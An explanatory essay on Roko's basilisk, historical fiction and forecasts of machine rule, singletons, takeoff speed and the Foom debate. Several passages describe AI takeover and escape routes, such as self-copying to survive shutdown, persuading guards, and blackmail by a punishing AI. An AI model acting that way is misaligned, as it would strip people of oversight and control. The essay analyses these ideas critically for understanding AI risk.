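# The AI That Will Rule Humanity: Singletons, Roko's Basilisk and the Argument About Loss of Control

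## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence (AI) punishes people who knew it could exist and did not do enough to help create it. A user named Roko posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong in July 2010. The basilisk of European legend is a serpent that kills with a glance, and the name fits because the argument supposedly endangers anyone who hears it. The thought experiment builds on a much older idea, that people will build a machine and end up living under its rule. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI also consider part of that idea when they ask whether people could lose control of the systems they build. The thought experiment and the research share a vocabulary and some premises, so they are easy to confuse.

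### The claim in five steps

*Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, asks what we should do if we are certain that AI will become self-aware and eventually all-powerful. The popular answer is that we should help create it. According to this story, an AI will one day rule the world and punish everyone who knew it might come but didn't help. Anyone who has heard the story can no longer plead ignorance, so the safe course is to contribute money or work to the AI's creation.

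Told at that speed it sounds like a single thought, but it contains five.

1. People will build machines far more able than themselves.
2. One of those machines will hold power that no one can challenge.
3. It will want to have existed sooner, and it will punish people who knew of it and did not help.
4. The expectation of that punishment can move people now.
5. So it is rational to give money or work.

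Steps 1 to 3 are forecasts, and each presupposes the one before, so we multiply their chances to get the chance that all three hold. Suppose someone gives step 1 a chance of 80%, step 2 a chance of 50% if step 1 holds, and step 3 a chance of 10% if both hold. The chance of a punishing ruler is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. A puzzle that begins "if we are certain" of an all-powerful AI assumes that the first two chances are 100%.

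Step 3 combines two claims. According to LessWrong's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, Roko had in mind a highly moral AI, which would want to exist as soon as possible, and he argued that it would use blackmail to give people a stronger incentive to create it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an AI might prefer to exist sooner without punishing anyone.

Step 4 needs a mechanism, since the machine does not exist yet and cannot communicate with anyone. An example on LessWrong illustrates one with two agents, Alice and Bob, where Alice lives earlier. Bob's program produces things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows the program exactly, so she knows what Bob will do in either case before he is switched on. This is usually called acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the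 threatener would do, with no contact between them.

Even if that mechanism works on people, step 5 does not immediately follow, because a person can fear a danger without having a good reason to act on it. Whether an expectation ought to move people is a question about rational choice, separate from the psychological question of whether it does.

The steps also differ greatly in age. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which the machines never take control, and notes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the book when he touched on the subject. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) wrote of a machine that would leave human intelligence "far behind". Steps 1 and 2, or something close to them, therefore circulated for generations before LessWrong existed. Steps 3 to 5, the punishment and what it is supposed to make us do, came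 together in Roko's post.

### LessWrong, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

In February 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, decision-making and AI. It grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Anyone with a few points of "karma", the site's score for contributions, could publish on LessWrong, so publication did not mean that anyone else agreed with a post.

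Yudkowsky had already co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He was concerned with the control problem, which is how to specify safe goals for any AI systems that come to surpass people in intelligence, and how to gain confidence in the way they reason. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He also proposed timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice for agents whose decisions are linked even though neither decision causes the other.

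LessWrong describes Roko's basilisk as an attempt to use Yudkowsky's decision theory as an argument against Yudkowsky's own goal for AI. His work therefore contributed to both the warnings about AI and the story of the AI that punishes, which helps explain why outsiders have had trouble telling them apart.

### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. A program that could outdo the best physicist, novelist and diplomat at their own work would qualify, but one that could only play chess would not. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and cannot, for example,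 hold a real-time conversation. His definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, so the self-awareness in the popular version is an addition that none of the five steps needs.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Good argued that a machine far surpassing any person in all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, since that is one of those activities. It could therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. For example, a system might need a year to design its successor, the successor a month to design the next, and that third system only a week. Writers also use the word "singularity" loosely for this. In Roko's post it meant an intelligence explosion, whereas The Conversation uses it for an AI that becomes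 self-aware and all-powerful.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations sometimes omit this condition. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a page of extracts, ends the sentence just before it. This removes the worry about control and makes the sentence read as purely good news.

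Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong lesson from its training, and no malice was involved. The review also mentions an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". It counts that chatbot as misaligned only in the sense that it produced outputs nobody had intended.

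Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain control, or can do so only at great cost. An example would be a system that copies itself onto servers in a dozen countries and keeps running there after its developer shuts down the original. A stolen AI system that obeys the thieves does not meet this definition, because it is still under somebody's control even though its owner has lost it. Definitions vary, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions based on failed human oversight, on systems operating outside human control and on systems actively undermining it, and criticizes much of this literature for not explaining what control is.

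Misalignment and loss of control often appear together, but neither guarantees the other. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, but its makers could switch it off at any time. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a person might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less of it. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, where systems defeat the measures meant to restrain them, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

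An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold the power to decide what happens and people no longer do. Parliaments might still meet while AI systems ran the armies, banks and power grids and nobody could overrule them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, discussion of loss of control is usually about takeover by capable, misaligned systems. The runaway copies on a dozen countries' servers would fall well short of a takeover if governments carried on governing. Many AI systems might share power after a takeover, but Step 2 requires a single ruler. The world would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no one can challenge.

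Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It doesn't have to involve AI, since an asteroid could also kill everyone. Humanity's prospects could also collapse permanently without everyone dying. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that if regaining control of AI became impossible, extinction would not always follow, but the result would probably be an irreversibly worse future, and in the extreme case one in which humanity no longer mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts consider outcomes as severe as humanity's marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

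These terms don't fit Roko's AI well. In most accounts of AI takeover, the problem is that the system has the wrong goals, but Roko's AI was supposed to punish people because its goal was the right one, to carry out humanity's own considered wishes.

### Prediction, threat and warning

"AI will rule us" can be a prediction, a threat or a warning, and each needs quite different support.

In 1998, Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Part of his case rested on estimates of the brain's computing power. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. That comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. A second estimate, scaled up from the computing power needed to imitate the human retina, gave 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December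 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, the best machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024.

Every number in that chain is open to dispute, and Bostrom himself doubted that the doubling rule had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He also said that hardware was only half of what was needed, because someone would have to find the software too. These disputes are about facts. The prediction doesn't require readers to do anything, and we will know by 2034 at the latest whether it was right.

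A threat announces harm that the target can avoid by complying. For a robber's threat of "your wallet or your life" to work, he must be able to do the harm, the victim must believe that he would, and the harm must depend on what the victim does. An AI that would harm everybody alike fails the third condition. It gives nobody a reason to help build it, because helpers would fare no better than anyone else. Evidence that advanced AI would be dangerous in general is therefore not evidence for step 3, which requires an AI that knows who helped and who refused, and treats them differently.

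A warning also concerns harm that people can avoid, but the speaker wants them to avoid it and will not inflict it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a warning. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book argues that true AI, if people achieve it, might pose a greater danger than nuclear weapons, especially if they do not manage its development carefully. A warning needs a credible account of how the harm could happen and some reason to think that the recommended precaution would help. It can be worth heeding even if the harm is unlikely, just as it can be worth insuring a house that will probably never burn.

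*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) groups routes of this kind as "threat models", a term from security work for a detailed account of how harm could come about. One argument it reviews, from a 2022 work by Cotra, is that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is likely to end in loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

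Predictions, warnings and threats also have to be judged differently when the event they describe doesn't happen. If there is no superhuman AI by the end of 2034, Bostrom's prediction was wrong. If people heed a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may still have been sound. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so the victim can learn little about whether it was real from the fact that no punishment came.

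The two arguments also have different practical implications. Someone who accepts the basilisk has a reason to hurry and help fund the machine, while the warning about loss of control is a reason to take care, which may mean going slower or not building it at all. But people can urge haste without relying on a threat. Good wrote, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", a line quoted at the top of organism.earth's extracts. He wanted the machine built soon because he thought people would need it.

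## How machines came to be imagined as rulers, 1863 to 2004

Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would end up in charge of us, about a century before Good wrote of a machine that would be our last invention. Butler thought people would come to need machines too much to stop using them. Since then, novelists, playwrights and scientists have proposed other ways for a tool to become a ruler. In some versions the machines revolt, and in others people hand them command.

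### Dependence

Butler was an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press. It appeared on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. He traced one line of descent from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, and another from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals.

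Butler's machines come to rule without planning to. People keep improving them, give them more power to regulate themselves, and spend more of their own lives tending them, until man becomes to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would still need people to build, fuel and repair them. That need protects people only while it lasts, and Butler admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help, though he thought the days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" between steam engines were remote.

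Then he abruptly calls for the destruction of every machine. If readers reply that this is impossible, he says, their answer proves that our servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but its reasoning has a gap. If we can't give something up, we depend on it, but we depend on plenty of things that don't rule us, such as wheat.

Butler turned the idea into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines. He recalled in a later preface that he wrote the newspaper letter before any other part of the book. A scholar has persuaded the country's inhabitants that machines would eventually replace them. He argues that each new machine is a convenience and nobody decides to hand over power, so the servant becomes the master "by imperceptible approaches". By the time people notice, they can no longer survive without the machines and have to go on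 serving them.

The scholar also says that anyone who fails to do his best to advance machinery falls behind competitors who do, suffers for it, and may die. This penalty is a precursor of the basilisk's demand for support, but the harm comes from other people's competition in the present, and no machine intends it. For example, a weaver who refuses to buy a power loom goes bankrupt because his neighbour bought one.

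In another letter to the same newspaper, in 1865, Butler took a less gloomy view. He described machines as extensions of the human body, which would make them more like limbs than a rival species.

### Revolt

In *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1921), the machines want power. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures artificial workers. Its factory mixes their flesh in vats and spins their nerves in a mill, rather than building them from metal. The play made the word "robot" famous, and Čapek credited his brother Josef with inventing it.

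People give the robots their power through a series of decisions. Employers buy robots because they are the cheapest workers available. Human workers revolt and smash the robots, so people give the robots weapons for self-defence. Governments then turn robots into soldiers. Meanwhile, humans stop having children. The robots' leader, Radius, announces, "I wish to be the master of people." Finally, the robots form a union, which calls on robots everywhere to kill all people and preserve the factories, railways and mines.

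The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Dr. Gall, the company's head of research, confesses that he caused it by secretly making some robots more irritable and more like people. Helena, the managing director's wife, had begged him to, because she hoped that robots who resembled people would not hate them. The commercial director, Busman, replies that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots and the customers all over the world who kept ordering more, so on his account ordinary commerce would have led to the revolt even without Gall's changes.

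The robots' treatment of their friends and enemies is especially relevant to the basilisk. Helena saves Radius from the scrap heap and later stops a colleague from shooting him, but the robots spare no one for having helped them, and she dies with the others. They spare only Alquist, the builder, even though he has called making robots a crime and prayed to be free of them. Radius lets him live because he "works with his hands like a robot" and can build houses.

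Čapek did not intend the play mainly as a forecast. According to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a web guide to the play, he complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots when he was "much more interested in men".

### Speed and literal-minded goals

Alan Turing applied Butler's idea to computers. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he asked his listeners to suppose that people could build thinking machines. Such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described.

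Cleverness doesn't by itself confer power, and in the talk Turing didn't explain how machines that could outthink people would come to govern them. In a BBC broadcast the same year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he considered switching off the power "at strategic moments". Even if that kept the machines subservient, he thought, people would feel greatly humbled. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. Scholars still disagree about whether he was warning his audience, joking, or making fun of intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

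In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce more than people have put into it and need not stay under their control. His best evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighing factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Periodically, it stopped playing, reviewed earlier games and changed the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

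Wiener acknowledged that this was a narrow success. The program was clumsy at finishing games, and chess programs played only at a fair amateur level. He also thought that the brain would remain superior at some higher level for a long time. But his argument doesn't depend on a machine being cleverer than people overall, because a fast machine can also escape our control if it finishes acting before we understand what it is doing.

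Wiener compared the problem to a disease, locomotor ataxia. A patient's muscles may work perfectly, but he can't stand up because he gets no feedback from them about his position. Similarly, an off switch is useless to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier and is bankrupted by the unsold bottles.

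The same thing could happen in a nuclear war. A learning machine would have to train on war games, because enough experience of real nuclear war would probably leave humanity "already wiped out". If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points and destroy the country. Wiener likened this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

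Wiener's war machine pursues, without hostility or ambition, the purpose people gave it, which is not quite the purpose they meant. It may not rule anybody, since a machine that destroys a country by mistake removes people's control without taking over the government. Wiener did think that Butler's "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer, and he explained why by comparing machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

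Good's intelligence explosion offered a faster route to machine rule than Butler's gradual dependence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines once the explosion began. He thought the result could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

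In his better-known paper of the mid-1960s, Good asked instead for docility. The two requirements differ because a machine might sincerely aim to serve people and still refuse to let them interfere if it thought they would make things worse.

Good later became more pessimistic. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), he wrote in 1998 that "survival" in his line about humanity's need for such a machine should perhaps be "extinction". He had come to think that competition between countries would prevent people from stopping the machines. Yudkowsky still opened his long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by quoting Good's original argument.

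### One machine in command

Butler's and Čapek's machines rule as a species or a class. Two writers of the Cold War put a single machine in charge.

In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the American government gives a computer command of its nuclear missiles. The designers make the computer impossible to tamper with so that no enemy can disable it, which means they can't disable it either. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian, and the two link up. When the governments cut the connection, the machines use their missiles to force the governments to restore it. The machines then take command of the world, promising an end to war and killing people who resist.

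Unlike Butler's and Wiener's machines, Colossus makes threats that people can avoid by complying. These are ordinary threats, because the computer exists, it has missiles, and everyone can see what happens after a refusal. It does not reward its creators, and its chief designer, Charles Forbin, ends up living under its constant surveillance.

Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967) comes closer to the basilisk's cruelty. The United States, Russia and China each build a vast underground computer to manage a world war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers, AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures for 109 years. AM hates humanity for giving it a mind and leaving it trapped, unable to move about or create anything.

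AM torments people because they made it, whereas Roko's AI would punish them for not doing enough to make it. Someone who took the threat of AM seriously before it was built would have a reason to sabotage the computer rather than fund it. AM tortures the five survivors purely for revenge, not to influence anyone's behaviour, and they can't end the torture by cooperating.

### Forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s

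By the late 1980s some scientists were treating rule by machines as a realistic forecast, and not all of them objected to it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He expected people to accept the machines willingly. The machines would outgrow us as children outgrow their parents, and he thought we should be glad for them.

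In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but doubted that the resulting machine would be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He listed human extinction among the possible results.

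Vinge also argued that nobody would stop developing these machines, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built them first. He thought that locking the machine up would not help for long, because a mind that thought far faster than its guards could eventually give them useful advice that also enabled its escape. This partly fills the gap that Turing left, since the machine would gain power by persuading people, without needing an army.

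Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, opened *March of the Machines* (1997) with a picture of 2050 in which machines rule and use people as labourers. In 1998 he had a doctor implant a chip in his arm, and he later argued that humans should join the machines by upgrading themselves to keep up.

Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, thought the main danger was other people. In writings gathered in *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. Billions would die in a war between "Cosmists", who wanted to build them, and "Terrans", who wanted to stop them. As in Roko's basilisk, whether a person supports the machine can be a matter of life and death, but here human opponents do the killing, possibly before the machine exists.

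### The missing demand for support

No machine in these works punishes people for having failed to help create it. The works therefore lack the third of the basilisk's five steps, and also the fourth and fifth, which depend on that punishment. These are the best-known texts about machine rule, and an obscure story may have included such a punishment before the basilisk did. Several of the works also contain only part of the second step, which requires a single ruler, because their machines rule as a group.

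| Work | How machines gain power | Attitude to people | Steps present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter in The Press | People improve and tend them | Kindly | 1, part of 2 |
| *Erewhon*, by Butler | Dependence grows by small steps | None needed | 1, part of 2 |
| *R.U.R.*, by Čapek | Armed workers revolt | Hostile | 1, part of 2 |
| Turing's 1951 talks | They outthink people | Unstated | 1, part of 2 |
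| Wiener | They act too fast for people to correct | Indifferent | Part of 1 |
| Good | They design better machines | Depends on their design | 1 |
| *Colossus* | A government hands over its missiles | Controlling | 1, 2 |
| Ellison's story | A war computer absorbs its rivals | Hateful | 1, 2 |
| Vinge | Competition drives their development | Possibly indifferent | 1, part of 2 |
| Moravec | People welcome them as heirs | Benign | 1, part of 2 |
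| Warwick | They overtake people | Exploitative | 1, part of 2 |
| De Garis | Supporters build them despite a war | Uncertain | 1, part of 2 |

I. J. Good argued for building the machine early only because people needed it. A patient who funds research into a cure has the same kind of reason, which doesn't depend on fear of being punished for not helping.

### Yudkowsky's change of aim

Yudkowsky at first made a similar argument for haste. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote as a teenager in 1996, he called for superhuman intelligence as soon as possible. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he believed that a superintelligence could end death, poverty and disease. If he was right, each week of delay would mean roughly a million preventable deaths.

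The argument assumes that the superintelligence would want to help. Yudkowsky thought at the time that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so its makers would not need to get its goals right beforehand. He and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence quickly.

Over the next few years he gave up that assumption. He came to think that intelligence helps a system reach its goals but doesn't make those goals good, so a brilliant machine could pursue something worthless or deadly. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already treated the design of the machine's goals as a central problem. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he wrote that his earlier plans could have killed everyone if they had worked.

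This changed the case for haste. Delay only loses lives if a superintelligence is bound to be good, but if it might be deadly, delay could also allow time to prevent an irreversible mistake. By 2004, when Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for such a machine, the institute's first task was to make superintelligence safe. It still aimed to build one and believed that a good one could save enormous numbers of lives.

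## How one AI could come to hold all power

Yudkowsky's plan for a safe superintelligence and Roko's story about a punishing one both put a single machine in charge of the world, but most powerful technologies, from steam engines to computers, have spread to many owners. Anyone defending step 2 has to explain how one AI could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and why it would then take over.

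### What counts as a singleton

The ruler in step 2 is a singleton, but a singleton doesn't have to be a machine. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that the decision-maker at the top would be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

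Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton might not have a ruler in the usual sense. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, and the code could end up coordinating the whole world. A machine singleton might be almost invisible, enforcing a few background rules and otherwise leaving people alone.

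A singleton could solve problems that arise because nobody is in overall charge. Two countries in an arms race might both prefer to stop, but neither can trust the other to stop too. A singleton could force both to. Bostrom thought a singleton might also prevent wasteful competition for resources in space, or keep a small elite from using a technological breakthrough to harm everyone else.

People under a bad singleton would have nowhere else to go. When a state ruins its economy today, its citizens can emigrate, rival states can overtake it, and reformers can point to a country that does better. None of this is possible if one power governs everybody, and good enough surveillance might let that power last forever.

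Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations. The trend is less clear at the level of states, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding to 193 now. His forecast has no date, and a peaceful federal republic covering the whole world would fulfil it. Roko's argument needs the singleton to be an AI, so the chance of step 2 must be lower than the chance of a singleton of some kind.

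### The route in *Superintelligence*

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described how an AI in particular could get there. The route begins with a "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or longer. He summed up what determines the speed in a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

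Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, Bostrom expected people to supply most of the effort at first, with a promising project attracting more researchers and computers. At a point he called the crossover, the system would begin to supply most of the effort itself. Every gain in its ability would then add to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stayed constant, the system's ability would grow exponentially.

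Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, might even fall if developers found the right software when enough computers already existed to run vast numbers of copies. Bostrom also imagined a system that understood what it read only as well as a ten-year-old but read fast enough to master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The library example is outdated because it assumes an AI would reach human level before reading what people have written, whereas developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of text from the start.

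A fast takeoff can turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, that the leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. The faster an AI's abilities double, the greater the advantage such a lead gives.

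| Time for ability to double | Advantage from a two-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Four months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| One month | 4 times | 64 times |
| One week | About 400 times | About 67 million times |

If ability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has a system 1.4 times as able as its rival's, which is useful but hardly enough to rule the world. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as able. These figures assume that both developers follow the same growth curve and that one number can measure ability. They also don't show how much power the lead would bring, since being 64 times better at designing software doesn't by itself give a system 64 times as many soldiers.

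The holder of a decisive advantage must also choose to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use the advantage to form a singleton, because human leaders have scruples, fear losing what they already have, and can't always rely on one another. A government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI with different attitudes to risk might accept it. This only applies to an AI that controlling the world would help to achieve its goals, so speed alone does not establish step 2.

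### One project against the rest of the world

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this in 2008, in a long exchange of posts on *Overcoming Bias*. It became known as the Foom debate, from "foom", a word for a sudden burst of self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. He took human evolution as evidence that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and share most of their design, yet only humans build spacecraft. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be able to improve in a way that evolution could not.

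Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which spread through trade and copying. Farming and industry both made the human economy grow much faster, but neither allowed one small group to take over the world. In an article the same year, he suggested that after the next such change the economy might double every week to every month. He expected many firms and countries to take part in that growth, while Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one machine.

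Much of the dispute was therefore about whether AI has big secrets, meaning single discoveries that would put their owner far ahead. Hanson, who had worked in AI for nine years, said in a passage Grace quotes that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects with different designs might not be able to use each other's improvements, and that a self-improving AI would have little reason to sell its own.

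In a contribution to Grace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. By the same calculation, a developer spending $100 billion would need to become only about 100 times more productive, so the objection weakens as budgets grow.

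One reader replied that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal resources or defeat a few armies. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the reverse. Readers also argued about Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires after arriving with a few hundred men each. Disease and many local allies helped them, so they are poor examples of victory through technology alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, pointed out that an AI could also recruit human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war.

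In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that one project could win even if many advanced together without any sudden jump. If AI made technology progress ten times faster, a three-year lead would equal about thirty years of ordinary progress, and at a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months would equal the same. But the leader would have to keep its discoveries to itself. If secrets also leaked ten times faster, rivals would catch up ten times sooner, and the leader would be no further ahead than before.

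Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether a single AI would gain all power. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a limited job. One might design a chip, another might test the design, and a third might look for security flaws, and each would stop when its job was done. He argued that together these services could do everything a superintelligence could, including improving AI, without forming an agent with the goal of ruling.

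Grace also argues that copies of one AI could do more than the rest of humanity combined and still have no decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies and use them against each other.

Drexler's picture has two weaknesses. Customers will pay for systems that carry out long projects without supervision, so developers have a reason to build agents as well as services. And services that look separate may be copies of the same model. If that model had a harmful goal, thousands of copies might share that goal and cooperate, even if different companies had bought them.

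### Whether a system can keep improving itself

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, accepted Bostrom's equation but disputed that recalcitrance would stay low. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system that becomes ten times as intelligent can put ten times the effort into improving itself, but each improvement is ten times as hard. It therefore keeps improving at the same speed, without an intelligence explosion.

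Benthall then looked at prediction, since almost any plan depends on it. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them before it has seen any evidence.
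- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

He concluded that a system can't get very far by rewriting its own code, and that policymakers should pay more attention to who has access to data and hardware.

This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become all-powerful overnight on a disconnected computer. It is weaker when applied to an AI company, which can buy chips, run experiments and collect data. For this reason, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including the people and processes that evaluate, train and deploy each new AI. A limit also offers little protection if it is high enough. An AI that made perfect use of the world's largest data centre might do things far beyond what people can do.

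Bostrom said a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately increasing recalcitrance, if effort grew quickly enough, although Benthall wrote that Bostrom did not mention the possibility that recalcitrance might rise. To see how quickly effort would have to grow, suppose it grows as *I*ᵃ and recalcitrance as *I*ᵇ, where *I* is intelligence. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. If *a* and *b* are equal, growth is linear, which is Benthall's case. If *a* exceeds *b* by less than 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential. If the difference is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is larger, growth is faster than exponential.

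So the disagreement is about the sizes of two exponents, which neither man had measured. Benthall himself said that his argument was not decisive.

### The race in 2026

The public record shows that the lead in AI changes hands often, which we would not expect if one project were already pulling away. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's report on Epoch's findings, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since it lost first place in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks.

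Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on tests of professional work such as tax and legal reasoning.

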